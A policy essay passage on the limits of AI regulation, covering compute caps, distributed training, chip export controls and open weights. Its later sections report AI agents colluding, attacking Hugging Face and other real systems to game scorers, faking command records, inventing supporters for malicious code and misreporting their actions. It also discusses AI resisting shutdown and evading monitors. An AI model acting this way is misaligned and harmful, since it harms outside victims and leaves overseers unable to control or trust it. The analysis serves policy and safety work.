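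A government that only wants to slow AI can do a lot by controlling large training runs, because new abilities usually appear first in the largest runs, which are the easiest to see and stop. But a cap on the size of runs doesn't restrict efficiency research. If developers had to stay at 10^26 FLOP and efficiency still tripled every year, their models would improve as though their compute had tripled every year. Progress might be slower than that, since researchers also need compute to test new methods, but it would not stop. Barnett concludes that a restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research as well. Officials would then have to monitor people and ideas, which compute controls were supposed to avoid.

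Even a short head start is useful to a government that wants to make AI safer. Testers can examine the first model that is good at finding software flaws, and the owners of important systems can repair the flaws it finds. They have to do this before smaller developers catch up, because the threshold does not stop those developers from gaining the same ability.

A permanent ban would be much harder to enforce as the resources needed to develop the technology fall. Governments would have to police a few companies at first, then thousands of laboratories, and eventually perhaps people at home. Barnett accepts that compute controls would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

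*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that companies' lawyers would look for ways around compute caps. It proposes limits on dangerous abilities, such as a system's ability to copy itself without help, that are as exact as the quantities in nuclear agreements, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Nuclear limits have lasted partly because physics sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for AI anywhere near the scale of today's training runs, so compute caps could wear down in a way that limits on abilities would not. But testers can confirm an ability only after somebody has trained a model that has it, which is too late if the purpose was to prevent that model from existing.

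### More computing after training

Thresholds also miss much of what developers do after the main training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways to make a model more capable with little additional training compute, such as letting it reason for longer before it answers or distilling it into a smaller model. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with further training, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. Somebody who starts from a published model trained with 10^26 FLOP can therefore change its behaviour with less than 10^24 FLOP. Thresholds are also a poor fit for neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's sparse signals and whose work is not measured in FLOP.

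Some newer training methods are also easier to spread across many locations. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem, a program grades them, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Separate machines can produce the attempts with little communication between them. According to Epoch AI, the start-up Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines or groups of machines over the internet for a model called INTELLECT-2. The machines producing the attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

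Hiding is harder if a model becomes dangerous only when its owner uses enormous amounts of compute on each answer. The owner then needs a large cluster, which officials may already be watching. Barnett makes this point too, though he thinks it is far harder to control the running of a dangerous model than its training. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a few chips can run a copy.

### Spreading a training run over many sites

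A large company could divide one training run among its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a plan for a 10-gigawatt run, about ten times the capacity of today's largest site, across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would process part of every batch of data, and the sites would combine their results before the next batch. A 4,800-kilometre ring of optical fibre would connect them. By this estimate, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days.

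An order to close one of the 23 sites would only reduce the computing available. If the sites were in different states, no single authority below the national level could stop the run, and if they were in different countries, perhaps no single authority could. However, each site in the plan would draw between 300 and 800 megawatts, and laying the fibre would require permits and trenches, so spreading the project out would not make it any harder to find. Epoch AI also expects companies to prefer single large campuses until they can no longer find enough power in one place.

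Volunteers and small firms can pool their computers over the ordinary internet, which may leave no large site to detect. Slow connections long made this impractical. Epoch AI calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years to train over typical home connections if the machines exchanged full results after every step. A method called DiLoCo lets each machine work alone for up to 500 steps before sharing its results, which reduces traffic up to 500-fold but wastes some compute. Using eight groups of machines instead of one is equivalent to losing a third of the compute, and a run with 10,000 groups might need six times as much compute for the same result.

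*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, in a project that anyone could join without approval. Its developers found the model broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in conventional data centres. The model is still far from the frontier. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models. The compute used in such runs had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, and at those rates it would catch up in about five and a half years.

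Epoch AI doubts that training runs on volunteers' computers will catch up with the leading models this decade, because volunteers would have to gather so many chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, enough to match the previous generation of leading models but not the current one.

However, a project can cause a legal problem without reaching the frontier. The network that trained Covenant-72B performed about 9 × 10^17 useful operations a second in late 2025. In 100 days it could have completed about 8 × 10^24, slightly less than the EU's threshold. A somewhat larger network would exceed the threshold, and the Commission would then have to decide which of many anonymous participants had the duties of a developer. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or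 asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such training produces, though he thinks competent adversaries might disguise it.

Developers could also use the same methods to deceive cloud companies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) discusses "compute structuring", which means dividing a training run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees enough computing to report. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, so the traffic between the parts of a divided run may be hard to recognise. Providers would be more likely to notice such a run if they shared information about their customers.

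American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and criminals use a similar trick to avoid these reports by making many smaller deposits. Congress made this practice, known as structuring, a crime in itself, and banks must report patterns that suggest it. Neither measure catches everyone, but each has made it riskier to move large sums of cash. Splitting a frontier training run would be harder to hide than splitting cash deposits, because the developer would need to rent tens of thousands of chips from companies that compete for large customers and usually know who they are.

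### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. This is the largest test so far of whether a state can keep AI hardware from people determined to get it. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

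If all 140,000 chips were H100s in a single data centre, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks. Smugglers sell to many buyers, so most of the chips probably ended up in much smaller clusters. But Barnett points out that smuggled chips leave few formal records, which makes them hard to find if governments later agree to monitor all large clusters. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs a "know your customer" scheme just to learn how people get around the existing controls. Such a scheme would require sellers and cloud companies to check who is using their chips.

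The United States may lose more control over AI chips by choosing to allow exports than through smuggling. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028 or 2029. Three million chips is more than 20 times the central estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024.

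China cannot easily replace the missing chips. Its main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips fast enough to keep them running. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, Huawei would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Chinese chips also have less reliable software, so Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, though they can train on Chinese ones at a higher cost. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips already run popular models, and developers have begun to use them for training.

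The controls have therefore made frontier development in China slower and more expensive without preventing it. They may also weaken the American position over time, since they encourage China to make its own AI chips, which the US government cannot cut off. But a ban on supplying one company is easier to enforce than a ban on selling chips to a whole country, because a single company cannot respond by building its own chip industry.

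### What keeps a company in place

Relocating would give a laboratory less independence than Koonin's warning suggests. As of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use chips that they rent from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. All five are American, so if OpenAI moved its legal seat to Singapore, it would still train mostly on computers whose owners have to obey American courts.

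To leave completely, a developer would need a new host country with enough chips. The United States requires licences to export advanced chips to many countries, and its rules can also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. Both countries had money and electricity and were eager to host AI companies, but they still needed American permission to get the chips.

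Developers have a reason to look abroad for electricity. Epoch AI reports that requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the American grid take over 55 months to process, and that some companies avoid the wait by generating their own power. A country with spare power and quick permits could attract new data centres even if its rules were no looser. Staff can move more easily than power stations, and Barnett worries that researchers might move to states that refuse monitoring, but he notes that relatively few people can advance the frontier. Their colleagues would notice if a hundred of them left for the same country.

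Investors and customers also tie developers to rich countries. A frontier developer has to raise tens of billions of dollars, mostly from people who expect it to sell its products there. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. Two days later he said that the company had no plans to leave. His reversal suggests that OpenAI valued the European market too much to keep threatening to leave, though it is weak evidence of what the company would have done under a much stricter law.

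The best-known AI company to relocate so far is Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents. In 2025 it moved its headquarters to Singapore and dismissed most of its staff in Beijing. It could move quickly because it had far less to move than a developer of advanced AI. It built its product on other companies' models and had no huge data centres to replace. Chinese officials still had power over the company after its founders left China. When Meta agreed to buy it in December, the Chinese government opened a review of whether the deal complied with its rules on exporting technology.

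The cryptocurrency exchange Binance left China in 2017, soon after it was founded, when the government banned such exchanges. It moved through several countries and for years claimed to have no headquarters. In 2023 it pleaded guilty to breaking American laws on money laundering and sanctions and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion, because it had kept serving American customers. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, spent four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025. The United States eventually punished a company that had been avoiding regulators all over the world, but this took six years, during which a frontier AI developer could do a great deal.

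The EU's AI Act applies the same principle to AI models. It covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based or trained the model, and a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. A company that moves from California to Dubai therefore keeps all its European duties, and the Commission can still fine it or ban its model. But as with Clearview, such rules have little effect on a developer with no European customers.

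A developer that moves abroad to escape regulation also needs a host government that will leave it alone. A state that gains one of the world's most capable AI laboratories may want more control over it than the previous host did, especially if the work has military uses.

### When copies are already circulating

A developer that publishes its model avoids most of these difficulties, since it does not have to move or hide anything. The best open-weight models are about four months behind those of the leading companies. If the leading models gain a dangerous ability in January, people around the world may be able to download a model with a similar ability by May. The lag is an average and could be longer for the ability a government is worried about. Even so, four months is very little time to pass a law or repair vulnerable systems.

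The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Regulators can deal with the publisher before a model is released, because the publisher is usually a company they can identify and locate. After the release, they would have to find every cluster able to run the model.

The United States has already tried to control software of this kind. In the 1970s it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm, according to Sastry and colleagues. In the 1990s it treated strong encryption as a weapon under its export rules. Companies could use keys of any length at home, but they could generally export mass-market software only with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student broke one in eight days by trying them.

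In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program for sending email with strong encryption. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Customs officials investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, because the government did not restrict the export of printed code. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it. In January 2000 the government gave up most of its export controls on encryption. It let companies export ordinary encryption products after a review, and let people publish source code online if they notified the authorities.

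The controls had an effect while they lasted. Netscape made a version of its web browser with weaker encryption for foreign users, and many people abroad relied on encryption that a student could break. The government could influence a large company with products to sell, but it could do little about a free program already on thousands of computers.

This part of the history applies directly to open-weight models. A court order to stop distributing a model would bind the large websites that host it, making it harder for most people to get, but anyone who badly wanted a copy could still get one from somebody else. The encryption controls also failed partly because programmers in other countries could write equally good software. Chinese companies now publish some of the best open-weight models, so people could still download strong models if the United States banned publishing weights.

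Making a frontier model, however, takes far more hardware than writing PGP did. Zimmermann needed only a personal computer and his own skill, as did anyone who wanted to improve his program. A frontier developer needs a vast number of chips, which only a few companies supply. A government that can no longer recall the current model may therefore still be able to prevent the next one, which was never possible with encryption. Running a large model also takes more hardware than running PGP, which worked on any home computer. One copy needs several expensive chips, and serving a large number of users takes thousands. A criminal can afford to run one copy but would struggle to hide an operation large enough to serve that many users.

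A copied AI model also tends to lose value faster than copied encryption software. Good encryption from the 1990s still protected messages many years later, but an open-weight model soon falls behind the best systems. Defenders with newer models may then gain an advantage over attackers using the old one. This helps little if the old model can already explain how to make a biological weapon, because the instructions stay just as accurate when better models appear.

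American officials drew on the encryption rules when they first tried to control model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

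## What if AI systems themselves do not accept oversight?

Export licences for model weights, fines, market bans and shutdown orders all work on people, or on organisations made up of people, who can pay, go to prison, lose customers or change their minds. An AI system owns nothing, has no body to lock up and may run as thousands of copies, so a court that convicted one copy could not fine or imprison it. The other arguments against regulation mostly assume a developer who wants to escape the rules, but a system could escape oversight even if its developer sincerely wants to comply.

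The seriousness of this problem depends on who controls the computers that run the AI system. If the developer controls them, it can switch off a system that misbehaves, and a state can order it to. If no responsible person controls them, somebody has to find and disconnect every copy. A system capable enough to influence its regulators may keep them from ever ordering a shutdown, either by giving them false information or by changing their minds.

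Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, a broader definition than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A developer can be in that situation for days while still owning the computers that run the system, which is roughly what happened to OpenAI in July 2026.

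### Agents that exceeded their instructions

To test how well several models could attack software, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of these agents had impossible tasks, and METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. They had misunderstood the scorer, and by OpenAI's account the break-in did not improve their scores.

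OpenAI missed earlier chances to stop the agents. It admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams saw an agent sending unauthorised messages in late May. The staff who dealt with a security problem on 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating, and the tests resumed. METR found that the attack on Hugging Face wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish. Agents then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the runs, and it later quarantined the main model's weights. People regained control, but the attack on Hugging Face had ended about a week before OpenAI noticed it.

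METR's account is the most independent available, but it has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which agreed the scope with them and could remove any non-public information. They had so many transcripts that they gave much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation. One investigator, Greenblatt (2026), adds in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

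The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Anthropic's models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the internet open. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. The company has a commercial interest in that judgement, but an attack on targets that a model believes are fictional reveals much less about its willingness to harm real ones than a knowing attack would.

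The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience a few days later. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human volunteer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

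| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, except for installing software | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Usual safeguards | Reduced | Off, apart from the models' safety training | Developers' cyber filters off |
| Agents or runs involved | About 1,200 agents, of which about 700 attacked Hugging Face | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| Time from the first attack on outsiders to discovery | 10 days | About three months | About three days |

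Roughly one in 23,500 of Anthropic's runs went wrong, compared with one in twelve of AISI's. The gap reflects the set-ups more than the models, since Anthropic's Mythos 5 took part in both. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in nine of 43 runs (21%), against one of 35 (3%) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Even this comparison is unreliable, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 unauthorised actions came from a single line of activity. A regulator cannot use these figures to estimate how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use, but they show that it is possible and that three capable organisations failed to prevent it.

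In September, OpenAI shelved the commercial release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model went beyond what its users had authorised and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. She also described a trade-off, which Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains: the model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Customers pay for persistence, so competition will keep pushing developers towards the trait that caused trouble in July. No law required OpenAI to accept a costly delay, and a rival facing stronger competition might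 not accept one.

### Who answers for an agent?

The simplest legal response is to ignore the system's apparent independence and hold people responsible. Brinsa, a commentator, writes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026) that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa gives the example of PocketOS, a small software company. In April, a coding agent there had a problem with its credentials, found others in an unrelated file and used them to delete the company's main database. Calling the agent "rogue" would leave out the people who gave it access, stored the credentials where it could find them and kept the backups nearby.

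Liability works if someone solvent is responsible and the damage is not too large. Suppose that a developer has assets of $50 billion and a 1% chance each year of causing $300 billion in damage to others. The expected damage is $3 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $0.5 billion because it can lose no more than its assets. It would therefore have no financial reason to spend $1 billion a year on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard would prevent $3 billion a year in expected damage. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, but only up to the amount insurers could pay.

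For harms of that size, the law has to require precautions in advance. The July incident suggests some. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it added the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get. It also estimated that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it had not been running this monitoring on those tests. OpenAI worked out both figures afterwards and had used what it learned to improve its monitors, so they may perform worse against new behaviour. Still, the company had most of the tools it needed, and a regulator could have required it to use them if the law covered internal tests. Whether EU law does is disputed, and EU officials questioned both developers after the incidents.

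Testers switch off some safeguards to find out what a model can do at its worst, so a rule that every safeguard must stay on would limit what they can learn. AISI had allowed internet access for the same reason. It now plans to restrict that access and to watch tests while they run instead of relying on general security alerts. Biologists took a similar approach at the 1975 Asilomar conference on the uncertain dangers of splicing genes. They agreed to match the containment of each experiment to its estimated risk, and to defer experiments they could not reliably contain. Many countries soon turned the guidelines into laws or conditions for funding. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, doubts that AI researchers could repeat this by themselves. Almost all the biologists worked for public institutions and trusted one another to observe a moratorium, whereas AI developers compete.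 He therefore wants states to enforce a ban on uncontainable AI.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes instead that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal instructions, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. The law would place duties directly on the agents without giving them the rights of a person. Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating a few statutes into code, which works badly for a word like "reasonable". Current models can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, so O'Keefe and colleagues think developers could train them to respect a broad range of laws, including the core of criminal and constitutional law.

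The proposal would also make it harder for developers to resist regulation. A company that wants to hide a training run or falsify a safety report now needs employees to help, and some of them may refuse or disclose it. If AI agents do most of the work and obey every instruction, the company no longer needs those employees. O'Keefe and colleagues call such agents "AI henchmen". A law-following agent would refuse to help with the deception, as a conscientious employee might.

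The 2026 incidents give some idea of how difficult this would be. Several OpenAI agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task or unethical, and some refused to join it. Another hesitated but went ahead when a fellow agent told it to, treating the instruction as permission. Anthropic's Mythos 5 reasoned correctly that one of its actions would be wrong on the real internet, but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An older model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real but continued, while an unreleased newer model stopped.

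Most of these systems evidently knew the relevant rule, but they misjudged the facts, the limits of their authority, or how much the rule mattered compared with finishing the task. More legal training would do little to prevent the first two errors. The newer model's behaviour is encouraging, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

Regulators would also have to check that an agent follows the law. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to demonstrate this before they deploy agents in the most sensitive roles. But a model might pass a test only because it suspects it is being tested. Testers can reduce this problem by checking records of real work or making tests more realistic. More realistic tests carry a risk too, since Anthropic's models have mistaken real companies for invented ones.

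It also matters whose law an agent follows, because an agent that obeyed every statute of a repressive state would help that state police its people effectively. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking agents to refuse illegal acts, which does not oblige them to carry out every lawful one. Dissidents would still be worse off if the agents had to report them.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

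Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, explain why punishment might fail to deter an advanced AI even if it understands the threat perfectly. Suppose the AI has a goal its makers do not share. Once the makers find out, they will want to switch it off or retrain it, and either would end its pursuit of the goal. If the AI expects this whether or not it behaves well, a threat to switch it off for breaking the law gives it no additional reason to obey.

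Both sides may then attack although both would prefer peace. Some invented scores illustrate the problem. The first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to people, and the second is its value to the AI:

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave it running | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People try to shut it down | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the AI does, people score higher by trying to shut it down (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Likewise, the AI scores higher by attacking, whatever people do. Each therefore ends up with 1, when each could have had 3 if neither had done so. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

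Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be switched off would solve this. People could not credibly promise to respect it, especially as the AI became more powerful, and any benefit to one side would be a loss to the other. They propose instead to let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue over certain wrongs, as companies do. An AI could then trade its work, perhaps a cancer treatment, for computing power to use for its own purposes. A single contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, since nobody would be left to enforce it. But thousands of small deals could be enforced one at a time, and the prospect of many more would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

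In the example, suppose future trade is worth 4 to each side if both stay peaceful. The top left cell becomes 7, 7, and neither side can now gain by attacking a peaceful partner, because 7 is more than 5. The bottom right cell stays the same, so if people expect the AI to attack, they still do better by trying to shut it down, and the AI still does better by attacking if it expects them to try. Trade therefore makes peace a second stable outcome alongside conflict, but the two sides can reach it only if each first has some reason to trust the other.

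Trade must also remain at least as valuable to an AI as conquest. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. An AI whose time is extremely valuable might pay people to do less valuable work. But the principle guarantees only that trade is worth something. If the AI could score 50 by seizing all the land, power stations and chips that people use, trade worth 4 would not restrain it. Salib and Goldstein accept that the incentives they propose fail once people have no meaningful comparative advantage left, though they expect this to happen later than many fear.

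Salib and Goldstein also make a smaller claim that is easier to defend, that these rights would make ordinary deterrence possible. A system with property can pay a fine, so the state could forbid it to buy weapons, redesign its own mind or run influence campaigns, and punish it if it did. The rights might also let a hostile system grow rich while it waited to act, which they regard as a serious but less likely danger.

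Nothing in the 2026 incidents suggests that current systems would respond to such an offer. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and Anthropic saw no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own. It is also unclear who the other party to the deal would be when 1,200 copies of similar models act together and one breaks it. The proposal would suit emulated people better, since they would have human wants and perhaps a stable identity. Among AI systems, it would suit only later ones with lasting aims, and a legislature does not need to adopt it until there is evidence that such systems exist.

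### Software that nobody can alter

All these measures assume that somebody can still change the system or negotiate with it. Courts have already dealt with a much simpler program that nobody could change. Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency service that pools many users' deposits so that outsiders cannot tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. It runs on smart contracts, which are small programs on Ethereum, a network of thousands of computers around the world. In 2020 its developers gave up their power to alter or remove the main contracts. Anyone could still use them, and North Korean hackers laundered hundreds of millions of dollars through them.

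The US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022, which made it illegal for Americans to use. Its traffic fell sharply, but its smart contracts kept working. Six users sued, and on 26 November 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favour. The sanctions law let the government block foreigners' property, but the judges held that the unalterable contracts were not property because nobody could own them or keep anyone else from using them. They left it to Congress to update the law. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025.

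The authorities had more success against its developers. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to five years and four months in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025 a jury in New York convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. In March 2026 the prosecutors asked for a second trial on the two undecided charges. Their case relied partly on things the developers kept running, such as the website most people used to reach the contracts.

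A legislature could close the gap the Fifth Circuit found by passing a sanctions law that covers software without an owner. The state could then punish people who supplied an uncontrolled AI with money or computers. But the law would not shut the AI down, just as the sanctions did not stop Tornado Cash while they were in force. The prosecutions may deter the next developer from releasing a system it cannot recall, but that helps only if the dangerous system has not already been released.

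An advanced AI would be easier to stop than Tornado Cash in one respect and harder in others. Ethereum's computers all keep a copy of the same small programs, and their operators earn money for running the network. Each copy of a large AI model needs several expensive chips, whose owners could disconnect it if they knew it was there. But a smart contract only responds to its users, while an AI agent could look for new machines, earn or steal money and try to mislead investigators. Chesterman warns that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any one jurisdiction. Police face a similar difficulty with cybercrime, although they can sometimes find a human suspect.

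### What states could do about an AI at large

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a swarm like OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, using a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes his estimate that the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Amodei was arguing for slower development when he made this forecast. None of the 2026 incidents involved a model that established itself permanently on other people's machines, and Anthropic found that its models had not copied themselves out of the company.

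In RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer assumed that an AI had already spread around the world and examined three last resorts for stopping it. States could detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude to destroy electronics below with an electromagnetic pulse. They could shut down the internet. Or they could release specialised software to hunt the AI or compete with it for computing power.

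Disabling an AI's computers across a large area with electromagnetic pulses would take many nuclear explosions. The effects on the computers that mattered would be uncertain, and the damage to power grids and hospitals would be terrible. Shutting down the internet would be difficult because it was designed to keep working when parts of it fail, so it has no central switch. Thousands of operators would have to act together while losing their own means of communication. Software built to hunt down the AI might be slower than its target, or escape control itself. Vermeer concluded that existing tools may not provide an effective answer, and that states should plan and coordinate before they need one.

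Vermeer's scenario is close to the worst case. If an AI had reached a few hundred machines in one country, the authorities could use ordinary measures, such as disconnecting a data centre or asking a cloud company to close accounts. Police and companies have taken down many criminal botnets this way, often by seizing the computers that control them. A system that could run without central control computers would be harder to remove.

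Officials would also have to distinguish an AI attack from an ordinary fault. In November 2026 outages hit Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority. According to IBTimes UK, the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that a contact in the technology industry believed superintelligence might be responsible, although Mullin was almost certain that there had been no cyberattack. Investigators pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. A government that mistook such faults for an AI attack might cut off hospitals and banks needlessly, and repeated false alarms might make it too slow to respond to a real attack.

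### Regulators who depend on the systems

An AI that could persuade the people in charge to leave it alone would have little need to escape. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked developers at a conference in November how people could "retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves". There is no public evidence that an AI system has influenced its regulators on its own initiative, but several of the abilities it would need have appeared separately.

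One way AI systems could resist oversight is by falsifying records. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command. These were all small experiments, easy to spot and aimed at the automatic scorer, but an inspector would rely on the same kind of transcript. AISI's worst case involved deceiving a person by inventing supporters to make a request look popular. Public consultations and legislators' inboxes are vulnerable to the same tactic, which human lobbyists have already used.

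Regulators' dependence on AI systems may matter more than deception by those systems. METR's investigators needed AI agents to read a thousand long transcripts, and any regulator with a large caseload would be in the same position. If the agents share the faults of the models under investigation, they may overlook those faults. An agency can reduce this risk by using models from different developers, checking random samples by hand and keeping original logs where no AI agent can edit them. These precautions take time and staff, so an agency under pressure will be tempted to skip them.

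A state that uses AI to run its tax system, hospitals and army may also become unable to switch the AI off without serious disruption, even if the AI does nothing to resist. The European officials who hesitate to ban a popular model face a mild version of the same problem. A government can keep the ability to switch the AI off by maintaining a second supplier, practising how to work without the system and leaving certain decisions to people, but it has to do this while the system is still replaceable.

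### What has to come before the loss of control

Stopping an uncontrolled AI system quickly matters because software can spread. Suppose one copy became two after a day, and the number kept doubling daily. If the developer stopped the system within three hours, there would probably still be only one copy. After ten days, the time OpenAI needed to discover the attacks in July, there would be 1,024. The shortage of suitable chips might slow the growth long before that, but the authorities would already be looking for copies in many places.

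OpenAI has become faster at responding to incidents since July. On 20 September, an agent in training reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. Mint reports that an alert went out after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. After the July incident, OpenAI had told staff to halt activity that triggers its most severe alerts if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this was one of those alerts, staff missed the target by about two hours. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person. A law could require such automatic shutdowns, and inspectors could test them with drills.

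| Measure | While the developer has control | After copies run elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Containment and monitoring of tests | Can prevent an escape or shorten it | Protects only against the next system |
| Security for model weights | Keeps every copy in a known place | No effect on copies already outside |
| Training a system to follow the law | The developer can find faults and retrain | Nobody can retrain the copies |
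| Liability and prosecution | Give the developer a reason to take care | May compensate victims, but do not stop the system |
| Contract and property rights for AI | Might remove a reason to resist | Might still allow a bargain, on worse terms for people |
| Registers of chips and checks on cloud customers | Reveal large projects | Help to find copies and cut off their computing |

Most of these measures lose their effect on a system once it has spread. Chip registers and customer checks keep much of their effect, because even a system without an owner needs somebody's hardware. States would have to set them up beforehand, since a cloud company that has never asked who its customers are cannot quickly identify a suspicious one. The most important measures also have to come early, because they act on developers who still control their systems and whom a government can inspect, fine or order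 to stop. A government that waits for proof that an AI will refuse to be switched off may get that proof only after there is nobody left who can be ordered to shut it down.

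## Would brain emulation be harder to regulate than AI?

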